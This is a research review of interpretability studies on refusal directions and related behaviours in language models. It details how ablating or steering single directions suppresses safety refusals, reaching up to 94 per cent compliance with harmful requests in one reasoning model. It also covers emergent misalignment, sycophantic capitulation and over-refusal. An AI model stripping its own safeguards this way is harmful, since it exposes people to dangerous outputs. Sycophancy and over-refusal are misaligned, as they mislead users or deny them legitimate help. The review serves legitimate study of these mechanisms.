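Most experiments so far concern refusals of harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, questions about things they don't know, and tasks they can't perform, such as listening to a recording. Sometimes they decline a harmless request by mistake. If the known direction controls only refusals of harmful requests, the other kinds could still depend on a larger part of the network.

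### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared eleven sets of prompts that a model should decline. Six sets involve safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. In four others, the requests treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do, leave out essential information or have no definite answer. They label the last set over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request that looks harmful. But they built its direction by comparing unsafe requests with similarly worded harmless ones, so it is more like another safety direction than an over-refusal one.

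In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B, they computed a difference-in-means direction for each set from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. They compared the Gemma directions with one another. Cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6 but varied widely. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and general safety were close to perpendicular, at 0.13. The safety directions formed one cluster and the four non-safety directions another.

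Small samples don't explain these differences, because the directions the researchers got from different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average similarity of at least 0.95. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, since each set covers many subjects. The researchers also rewrote safety prompts to keep their subject but ask for something the model can't do. Adding the direction from these rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects, and two had none.

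Some of the similarity between the directions may be an artefact. Ten of the eleven use the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same mean from two unrelated means makes the results more alike. Suppose two kinds of refusal have perpendicular means, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless mean is (0, 0, 1). The two directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has a length of √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. A similarity of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two directions share anything specific to refusal, and interventions are a better test.

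### Adding each direction

Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of each kind. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92 per cent for both kinds. Ten of the eleven directions did nearly the same in Llama and Qwen. The eleventh, for incomplete requests, had a moderate effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

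The team concludes that the directions act as a single control knob, but they acknowledge that the near-identical results appear only at high strength. At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At an intermediate strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse all the harmless prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 per cent of them.

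Both findings follow if refusal depends on the value along one direction, m. Adding a direction r with strength α raises that value by α(m·r), so a direction that overlaps with m half as much needs twice the strength. With enough strength, any direction that overlaps with m at all will cause refusal. The experiment is good evidence that the directions share a route to refusal, but it doesn't show that they all overlap with it equally.

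The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model steered towards "humanising" refusals replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it couldn't understand the question. A language model classified 25 steered refusals for each direction. In Gemma, all 25 refusals from the humanising direction cited the model's limitations, and all 25 from the general safety direction cited harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the humanising direction most often produced safety refusals.

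### A shared core with additions

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. In Gemma, any two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, depending on the pair and the layer.

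At every layer, some pairs of lists share fewer than 800 features, so the researchers' figure of about 880 common to all eleven lists can't be right. Using lists of 1,000 features may also exaggerate the overlap, since few features are active at a time and the lower-ranked ones may matter little. But the team also raised refusal in Gemma and Llama by adding the average of just the ten highest-ranked features. Random features had much weaker effects.

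Other features are specific to one kind of refusal. Some respond to requests for drawings, others to requests for speech transcription or for predictions tied to an exact date. On this account, each refusal direction combines the shared core with some of these features. The core makes the model refuse, and the other features influence the reason it gives.

The labels on individual features are less reliable than the overall pattern. A language model wrote them based on the prompts that activated each feature most. It labelled one shared feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when given prompts about crime, but connected the same feature with translating attached media when given requests the chat model can't fulfil.

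### Removing a direction

If all refusals depended on one shared signal, erasing it should stop every kind. Joad and colleagues tested this on a pooled set of prompts covering all eleven kinds. The table shows the percentage of refusals that each ablation turned into non-refusals.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
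| Result that the paper labels as mixed prompts | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| A curated set from one safety dataset | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Equal numbers of all eleven kinds (average of five samples) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions that the model refuses plainly (average of five samples) | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

For each model, the second row matches the appendix result for the best of the directions that the team designed to work on refusals in general, not on a single kind. In Qwen, that direction came from the curated set, which draws on a single dataset. In Llama and Gemma, it came from the best sample of short, plainly refused questions. These results contradict the paper's main text, which presents the second row as the effect of a direction built from equal numbers of all eleven kinds and treats its success as evidence of a shared core. Directions that did draw equally on all eleven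 kinds were much less effective on average.

Mixing many kinds of refusal therefore does not explain why a direction is effective. How researchers choose and filter their prompts evidently matters a great deal. The direction from the curated set removed 87.1 per cent of Qwen's refusals, while the direction from the general safety prompts removed only 12.5 per cent, even though both sets of prompts came from the same dataset.

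This also changes how to read the paper's finding that directions from a single kind of refusal "transfer poorly". In Gemma, erasing the hate-speech direction stopped one refusal out of 227, so it can hardly have worked on hate speech either. That looks more like a poor choice of direction than separate mechanisms for separate kinds of refusal. However, one single-kind direction, labelled over-refusal, removed most of Qwen's refusals (73.5 per cent in the main text, 91.8 per cent in the appendix).

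Joad and colleagues also write that ablating a safety direction suppresses safety refusals but leaves many others, which seems to conflict with the 1.8 per cent in the table. They base that claim on a separate experiment with 47 refused prompts of each kind. In Gemma, ablation eliminated refusals about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, but left between 34 and 45 per cent of refusals in the four non-safety sets. The two experiments can't have used the same direction in the same way, because the one in the table removed almost no safety refusals and the separate one removed nearly all of them.

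The results for the most effective direction in the larger test agree with the second experiment. In Gemma, it removed 97 per cent of safety and policy refusals but only 41 per cent of the rest. In Llama, the figures were 79 and 52 per cent. The Llama figures are less certain because the researchers chose prompts that a Qwen model refused, and Llama may have answered some of them without any intervention. One well-chosen direction can remove most safety refusals and many of the others, but something else helps to sustain refusals unrelated to harm.

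### Refusing by mistake

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that over-refusals, or refusals of harmless requests, don't depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful ones. They should if the model simply mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks, such as translation, on text that mentions something dangerous. The model often refused, even though translating a sentence about a poison, for example, is harmless.

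Erasing the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 per cent and over-refusals from 55 to 25 per cent. The researchers conclude that one general direction is unsuitable for correcting over-refusal, since erasing it removes more correct refusals than mistaken ones. This is a fair practical point, but the result is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The ablation removed more than half of both kinds of refusal (69 per cent of the correct ones and 55 per cent of the mistaken ones), and the experiment included only 75 harmful and 48 harmless refused prompts.

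Maskey and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts the intervention to the task. It eliminated over-refusals but still reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 30 per cent. Neither intervention fully separated the two kinds of refusal, so they probably share part of their mechanism. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at a layer near the middle of the network. Over-refusals varied along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests and differed between tasks.

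Over-refusal can also survive interference with a single attention head, as refusal of harmful requests usually does. When the team replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt that the model answered, at most 3 of 49 over-refusals turned into answers, and none of 10 refusals of harmful requests did.

Joad and colleagues found an even larger gap between correct and mistaken refusals in Gemma. They compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, and the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the usual refusal direction. The usual direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it includes the model's recognition of harm as well as its tendency to refuse. Comparing two sets of harmless prompts leaves out most of that recognition. The low similarity fits the finding by Zhao's team that models represent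 harmfulness and refusal separately.

### Refusing out of ignorance

A model may use similar words to refuse to give out a private phone number and to refuse to invent one, but for very different reasons. Son and colleagues compared these two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 groups of four matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, and another asks for something the model shouldn't provide. The other two are controls, each differing as little as possible from one of these prompts, that the model should answer.

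Each kind of refusal has its own controls, which removes the problem with shared harmless prompts. The researchers subtracted the controls from the refused prompts to get a knowledge direction and a safety direction. They did this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions they had trained further to refuse both kinds of prompt. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Choosing that layer makes the overlap look as large as possible, but it is still substantial.

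Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of c each have a component of length √((1 + c)/2) along the line midway between them. For these values of c, that component is 0.92 to 0.95 long, and the part specific to each kind of refusal is 0.32 to 0.39 long. Son and colleagues report these lengths as evidence of a dominant shared component, but they follow from the cosine similarity, so they are not additional evidence.

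A further test suggests that the overlap isn't symmetrical. The team trained a simple classifier to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it then separated knowledge refusals from their own controls with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50. The knowledge classifiers did very well on knowledge refusals, so they seem to rely on signs of ignorance that safety refusals lack.

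The signals specific to each kind became much stronger in the last layers, where they favoured words about availability for knowledge refusals and words about law and privacy for safety refusals. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning the model first commits to refusing and then works out the grounds. The second half of that description goes too far, because the asymmetry between the classifiers was present from early layers, so the model already carries some information about the grounds by then. A model also needs some reason to refuse before it can commit to refusing. The last layers may add only the wording of the explanation.

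Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts, much more in Llama and slightly more in Gemma. The results show that knowledge and safety refusals have much in common, but the researchers didn't erase the directions, so they didn't test whether one direction is necessary for both.

### Refusing because of an instruction

A user or developer can also make a model refuse by telling it to. Wang and Miehling compared this kind of refusal with safety refusals by measuring steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions needed to induce and suppress a behaviour reliably. Adding directions improves control up to that number, after which control levels off. They count an intervention as successful only if it has the intended effect and the reply is coherent, because otherwise a model that produced nonsense would seem to have stopped refusing.

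Researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One direction was enough to control safety refusals. Adding it caused refusals, erasing it removed them, and using more directions helped little.

Erasing that direction worked even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, but did little when the prompt told it to refuse *every* request. This may be because the direction carries information about whether a request is harmful, which the model needs to follow the first instruction but not the second. However, the altered Llama-2 models in the 2024 study still refused many harmful requests when their system prompt told them to avoid harmful content, so this explanation can't hold for every model.

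Wang and Miehling looked for new directions for instructed refusal, where a model refuses because it was told to, by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even five of these directions didn't reliably control it. Erasing them didn't suppress refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The researchers infer that instructed refusal has a much richer structure than safety refusal.

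These results don't establish that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. In Llama, erasing the five directions also failed to make the model answer plain harmful requests, although erasing a single safety direction is enough to do that. The search therefore missed a direction that is known to work. One reason may be that it used activations from the end of a finished reply, which may reflect what a refusal looks like more than what leads the model to refuse. A better search might find fewer directions that control instructed refusal.

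The extraction method also mattered for safety refusals. Wang and Miehling extracted directions in three ways, all of which worked in Qwen. In Llama, principal component analysis (PCA) worked less well than the other two. PCA subtracts the average before finding the directions of greatest variation. If every harmful prompt differed from its harmless partner by the same vector r, the average difference would be r, and subtracting it would leave nothing to find. PCA can therefore discard the signal that a difference in means captures.

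### One dimension or several?

The finding that safety refusal needs only one dimension seems to conflict with earlier results. Wollschläger's team got more harmful answers from Gemma 2 2B by erasing four independent directions together than by erasing the difference in means. Winninger also found that extra directions helped in Qwen3 8B.

Some of the conflict arises because studies measure different things. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control, whereas a cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that can each give control. Refusal can therefore have a steering dimensionality of one and a five-dimensional cone, just as a lamp can have five switches, any one of which turns it off.

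The gains from erasing independent directions together are harder to reconcile, because they show that erasing one direction left some refusals in place. Differences between models may explain this, since the three teams tested different sets of models. If erasing one direction removes nearly all refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing more can add little there, but it could add more in a model where the first removes only half.

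The teams also used different searches and tests. Wollschläger's team trained its directions to have a chosen effect and not to influence one another. Each was fairly weak alone, so adding more was certain to help up to a point. Wang and Miehling extracted theirs from differences between harmful and harmless prompts, which might miss directions that matter but vary little between those prompts. They also tested only 50 harmful requests. They checked whether the model stopped refusing, while the other two teams checked whether it gave a harmful answer. A coherent but evasive reply passes Wang and Miehling's test, so control may seem to level off earlier in their results.

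Running all the searches on the same models and prompts, with both measures, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, "one-dimensional" is best read as a result about particular models and tests, not as a fixed property of refusal.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a refusal signal a second route. Once a model has written that a request is harmful, later layers can use those words to produce the signal again, even if an experimenter has changed the activations.

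In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested both routes in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, and steered it by subtracting a refusal direction from its activations.

| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
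| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The low figure of 39 per cent applies only when the model answers after reading its original reasoning, which it wrote without steering and which led to a refusal. Steering worked better when the researchers removed that reasoning, so the text evidently helps to sustain refusal. When they steered the model while it wrote both its reasoning and its answer, it complied with 94 per cent of requests. One direction can therefore control most refusals in this model, as long as steering is applied to both the reasoning and the answer.

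Yang and colleagues describe the activations and the chain of thought as redundant signals, and their figures give some support for this. The model refused 61 of the 100 requests when it was steered with its original reasoning in place, and 52 when its reasoning was replaced without steering. These add up to 113, so it must have refused at least 13 of the same requests in both cases. With both changes together, it refused only 6. The model therefore refused at least 7 requests, and possibly many more, after either change alone but not after both together.

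Redundancy predicts this result, but a threshold would also produce it if those requests had an especially strong signal. Steering may also have weakened the signal in the activations without removing it. The redundancy is unusual, because the model writes its reasoning using the same activations that steering changes. A single intervention early enough can therefore disrupt the signals in both the activations and the reasoning.

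*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, by Yin and colleagues, describes reasoning that weakens refusal. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at each point in the chain of thought. In several models with poor safety records, the classifier's refusal score rose as the model considered a harmful request, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

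The score may partly measure recognition of harm. The team trained the classifier on harmful prompts that the model refused and ordinary prompts that it answered, so harm and refusal occurred together in the examples. But the request is as harmful at the end of the reasoning as before, so a change in the request can't explain the sudden drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. As described earlier, ablating a few heads that reduce refusal made the models safer, which is further evidence that something near the end of the reasoning suppresses the signal.

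In these models, repeating the refusal signal across hundreds of tokens doesn't make it very secure, because the signal has to get through the last few tokens to affect the answer.

The two teams' results are compatible, even though the models Yin and colleagues studied included the same DeepSeek model. Yang's team used only requests that the model refused, so its original reasoning had always led to refusal. Yin's team mainly wanted to know why models answer harmful requests after seeming to recognise the harm. A chain of thought can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on what the model writes and on what happens as it finishes.

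Some models also refuse without reasoning first. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters ended its reasoning immediately in 96 per cent of its refusals. But when the researchers forced the reasoning to end immediately, the model refused only 3 of 100 requests. Skipping the reasoning is therefore a sign of refusal in this model, but it is not enough to cause it.

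*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports a direction for this behaviour in a smaller DeepSeek model, as well as one for refusing or complying. Steering against the first direction made the model more likely to reason normally. In one example, the model then explained why the Tiananmen Square massacre is a taboo subject. Such models may therefore have partly separate controls for reasoning and refusal, although examples like this don't show how often reasoning affects refusal.

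### Larger and newer models

Model size alone doesn't determine whether one direction is enough. One direction was enough in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters in the 2024 study, but it isn't in Qwen3 8B and 14B, where erasing several directions together works better. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest models are the easiest to control with one direction, so size may matter among models that share a training method.

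*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports weak evidence of the same contrast between model families. The refusal direction works as expected in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, activations on refused questions pointed further along the direction than activations on multiple-choice questions, but the difference was close to zero. This is consistent with the direction capturing a small part of the refusal signal in Qwen3 8B, though the sample of refused questions was small.

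Training is a likely cause of such differences. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: training on example answers, on examples that include reasoning about safety, and on preferences between answers. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The model family also affected how reliably steering worked. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits.

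The main experiments comparing kinds of refusal used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion, where they think richer or more redundant circuitry might give different effects to directions that act alike in small models. Tests of several directions used models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the experiment that combined independent directions used a model with only 2 billion. Yang and colleagues intervened on one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

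Researchers have also begun to study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) is one example. The largest gap concerns the leading closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't change. Yang and colleagues point out that the companies don't release these models' reasoning in unaltered form.

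## Which other behaviours are localised, and which are distributed?

Refusal seems easier to disrupt than factual recall, but this may be because the best-known experiments used different interventions rather than because the behaviours differ. To study refusal, Arditi's team erased a direction at every layer, whereas McGrath's team studied factual recall by removing one layer's output, so later layers could still compensate.

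### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison of behaviours applies the same test (ablation for necessity or addition for sufficiency) to the same unit (a component or a direction). Wang and Miehling treat the two tests as complementary, so a result from one can't replace a result from the other. Refusal and recall look much more alike when results for components and directions are compared separately.

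| Behaviour | After losing a component | After losing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Usually survives | Usually fails |
| Recalling a fact | Usually survives | Usually fails for that fact |

The last cell is based on *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B. For 116 prompts that the model completed truthfully, the experimenters erased the direction associated with the true answer's token. The answer disappeared in 99 cases, while erasing a random direction removed it in 3. The model still wrote the right sentence, with only the name wrong. The experimenters present this as a check that the ablation works, since erasing a word's direction should stop the model from producing that word.

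The recall experiment needed a new direction for every answer, whereas erasing a single direction disables refusal of requests about fraud, malware and harassment. A fair comparison should therefore also consider how many different prompts one direction has to cover, and whether the experimenter erases it at one layer or at all of them.

### Character traits

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing a model's activations under an evil system prompt with those under a kind one. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) lists persona vectors among methods that steer models by adding directions, and mentions sycophancy as one of the traits. It also cites a 2026 study of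 the Big Five personality traits, in which directions detected traits well but were weaker at producing them.

Nearly perpendicular steering directions can also make traits look more separate than they are. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports directions for five traits of a model that acts as an agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. No cosine similarity between the directions was above 0.086, yet steering with them moved behaviour along one shared axis, from less agency to more. This resembles the refusal cones, where many directions have the same effect. Each direction also combined many sparse autoencoder features, with between 48 and 113 needed to account for half of its squared length.

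Adding a direction can't show that a behaviour depends on it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ran the missing ablation for one form of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions, pushed back on the answers, and counted a "flip" whenever a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their direction is the mean activation before a flip minus the mean activation before the model keeps its answer. They calculated it within each question so that the question's difficulty cancels out.

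They scored each direction by how well it separated flips from holds on questions not used to calculate it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. They then erased the direction at every layer, as Arditi's team had done for refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the confidence interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen's. They did not erase the direction in the 14-billion-parameter model.

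About three-quarters of the flips survived in the model where ablation worked best, whereas ablating the refusal direction removes nearly all refusal. The direction for giving in may have been a poor one. It scored 0.778 in Qwen 7B, while the same procedure found a direction that scored perfectly for whether the user had objected. Giving in may also have several causes, since plain doubt flipped more answers than emotional pressure did in Qwen 7B, and the reverse was true in Llama 8B.

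Aamir and Bin Adil argue that a direction's score predicts whether ablating it will matter, but they support this with only three ablations. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports a counterexample in which the direction that best separated the examples was the least effective one to ablate. A direction that separates examples well may therefore not control the behaviour well.

### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

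Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it praise dictators or recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that one direction explains much of it. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team computed the direction as a difference in means from a misaligned model and used it both to induce and to reduce misbehaviour. Models trained on different bad data gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

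Li and colleagues found that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. They then ablated directions in the model trained on bad medical advice.

| Direction ablated | Replies that were misaligned and coherent |
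|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Ablating the model's own direction removed 71 per cent of the misbehaviour, so that direction is important but not strictly necessary. In the last row, ablating a nearly unrelated direction more than tripled the rate of misbehaviour. This is good evidence against a universal misalignment direction, and it shows that an ablation can do more than remove a mechanism. The comparison includes no random direction, so it's unclear how much of either change would result from ablating any direction.

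Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used random controls and tested both necessity and sufficiency. Nadaf gave Qwen 2.5 14B, before any harmful training, identical replies to read after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small subspace representing the kind of speaker. Adding a vector from this subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 per cent of cases, while a random vector of the same size produced none.

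Whether the subspace is necessary for misalignment depends on when it is erased. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples led to 27.7 per cent misaligned answers. When Nadaf erased the subspace throughout fine-tuning, none of the answers were misaligned, whereas erasing a random subspace left 27.5 per cent misaligned. But erasing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned removed only 36 per cent of the misbehaviour. Only the second experiment matches the refusal studies, which also ablated directions in finished models.

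The perfect score during training is also less impressive than it looks, because the protected model did not learn the narrow bad habit either. The intervention may have stopped it from learning to give bad advice at all. Two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained after the later ablation, and Nadaf leaves open whether it used other routes or the intervention was too weak. Three attempts to remove the trait by editing the weights also failed, but Nadaf attributes this to editing the wrong directions in the weights, so these failures aren't evidence of backups.

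Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each copy, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's.

| Bad advice used in training | No replacement | Five selected heads | Five random heads (average) |
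|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures are rates of misaligned replies, based on only nine prompts with 16 replies each. Even so, five of the model's 576 heads accounted for between 41 and 75 per cent of the misbehaviour, and three of them were the same in all three copies. By contrast, refusal in Phi-4-mini barely weakened when Frank ablated five heads in one layer, though it collapsed after the loss of ten well-chosen ones. The difference in methods favours Haseeb and Tahir, because they restored a working output from the well-behaved model, whereas ablation only removes one.

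Emergent misalignment may also be too mixed to count as one behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted only 7 to 27 per cent of sparse autoencoder features, and that a small fraction of them made up most of the shift. This doesn't settle whether emergent misalignment is localised, because the same was true of harmless fine-tuning, and most of the features that shifted furthest had no evident connection with alignment.

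The "toxic persona" feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has a clearer connection. Its activity fell when researchers retrained a misaligned coding model on correct health information, but not all the way to its original level.

### Truth and sentiment

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated truth from falsehood, but adding it at four strengths did not make the model more truthful in a setting where it had learned to mislead. The truthful rate was zero beforehand and remained zero in 1,000 trials at every strength. The experiment could therefore only have detected an improvement, and the additions were small, at most 8.6 per cent of the activation's typical length.

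*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that adding directions for truth in one domain mostly made the model more truthful, though only slightly on average. Adding a direction that covered all domains made it less truthful, as did adding the sycophancy direction. For refusal, by contrast, the general direction is the effective one. Adding a direction doesn't test whether the model needs it to be truthful.

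Sentiment is unrelated to safety, but in one study it depended on a single direction almost as heavily as refusal does. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that erasing one direction removed 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Nearly half of that loss came from erasing the direction at commas alone, where the model had collected the sentiment of the preceding words.

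A newer result seems much weaker. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, derived directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models and erased the seven-dimensional subspace they span. On a balanced set of tweets, accuracy fell from about 87 to 78 per cent in both models. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the erasure removed about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy. On film reviews, it removed only 4 per cent of the above-chance accuracy in the smaller model and 10 per cent in the larger.

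Some of this loss was not specific to emotion. The emotion subspace holds a larger part of each activation than a random subspace does, so erasing it changes the activation more. When Khan and colleagues scaled the two removals to the same size, the loss from erasing emotion was 2.4 percentage points greater than the loss from erasing random directions in the smaller model, and 1.1 points greater in the larger one. The differences on film reviews were even smaller and could be due to chance.

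The two sentiment studies are compatible. The emotion subspace contained only 41 to 67 per cent of the direction that best separated positive from negative texts, and Khan's team never ablated that direction itself. Their result shows that sentiment survives the loss of a related subspace at a single layer, which is a much milder test than the ablation that refusal did not survive.

### Confabulation and refusal

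A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or make one up. Making one up without any sign of recognising the error is called confabulation. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether confabulation and refusal each have their own direction. On 784 factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. The refusals were admissions of ignorance, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei did not test whether they share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

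Kazei trained a classifier to tell refusals from wrong answers, then shifted the last layer's activation once along the classifier's direction, just before the model generated its first word.

| Original reply (30 questions each) | Strong push towards refusal | Mild push away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 30% refuse | 0% refuse |
| Refusal | 100% refuse | 40% refuse, 53% answer wrongly |
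| Correct answer | 57% still correct | 100% still correct |

After the strong push, 97 per cent of the wrong answers began like a refusal, but most then went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without touching its activations, produced refusals 37 per cent of the time, about the same rate as the push. The direction therefore seems to control the opening word, with the rest of the reply coming from ordinary text generation. Pushing away from refusal mostly turned refusals into made-up answers, so the model had not been holding back facts it knew.

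A single sparse autoencoder feature, whose top words are versions of "as", had the same effect at about half the strength. It made all 30 wrong answers begin like refusals. Other features that were active on refusals seemed to mark an apologetic or official tone, but steering with the apology feature never produced an apology.

Kazei concludes that the classifier's direction works through this one feature, but the strengths don't quite fit that conclusion. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, so if nothing else mattered, the classifier's direction should have needed about four times the strength, but it needed only twice. Kazei acknowledges that the rest of the classifier's direction also favours other refusal openings, such as "There".

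The same search through all 32,768 features found none that marked confabulation. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. Kazei suggests that the model confabulates by default when it tries to answer but lacks the fact. A direction for correctness was no more useful, since pushing the model either way along it corrected 17 per cent of wrong answers, mostly on a few questions where the model had already been nearly right.

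Kazei's failure to find a confabulation feature is weaker evidence than the discovery of a refusal feature. The autoencoder came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in its activations, so it could have missed a signal. Refusals were also easier to search for because they share an opening, whereas a made-up answer can begin with any name. Models may also differ in whether they refuse by default. Kazei cites earlier work which found that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku do, and that features for familiar names suppress the refusal. In such models, confabulation might be traceable to a familiarity feature that is active when it shouldn't be.

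Kazei pushed activations both ways along a direction but never erased it, so the study gives stronger evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal than that it is necessary. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes towards refusal turned 30 to 40 per cent of wrong answers into refusals, but pushes the other way left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place.

### Where steering fails

Refusal is also a poor guide to how well steering works in general. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the effects of steering vary widely across inputs and behaviours, as *Centered Ablation* notes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much larger scale. They derived directions for 150 concepts and added them to three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, producing 1.4 million replies. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered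 the prompt coherently.

Steering succeeded in between 11 and 23 per cent of replies, depending on the model and on how the researchers derived the direction. These figures combine results from weak and strong steering, so they understate what careful tuning could achieve. Weak steering had no effect, strong steering produced nonsense, and the useful range between them was wider for some concepts than for others.

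Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than some more complex concepts. Success rates were 7 to 15 per cent for surface features, 13 to 30 per cent for habits such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and 13 to 27 per cent for personas and topics. One possible reason is that a warning needs to appear only once, while writing in capitals requires the same choice at every word. Fan and colleagues only added directions, so a concept that is hard to steer this way might still depend on a single direction when it occurs naturally.

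### Where the line falls

The table brings together the results for refusal and for other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Unit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
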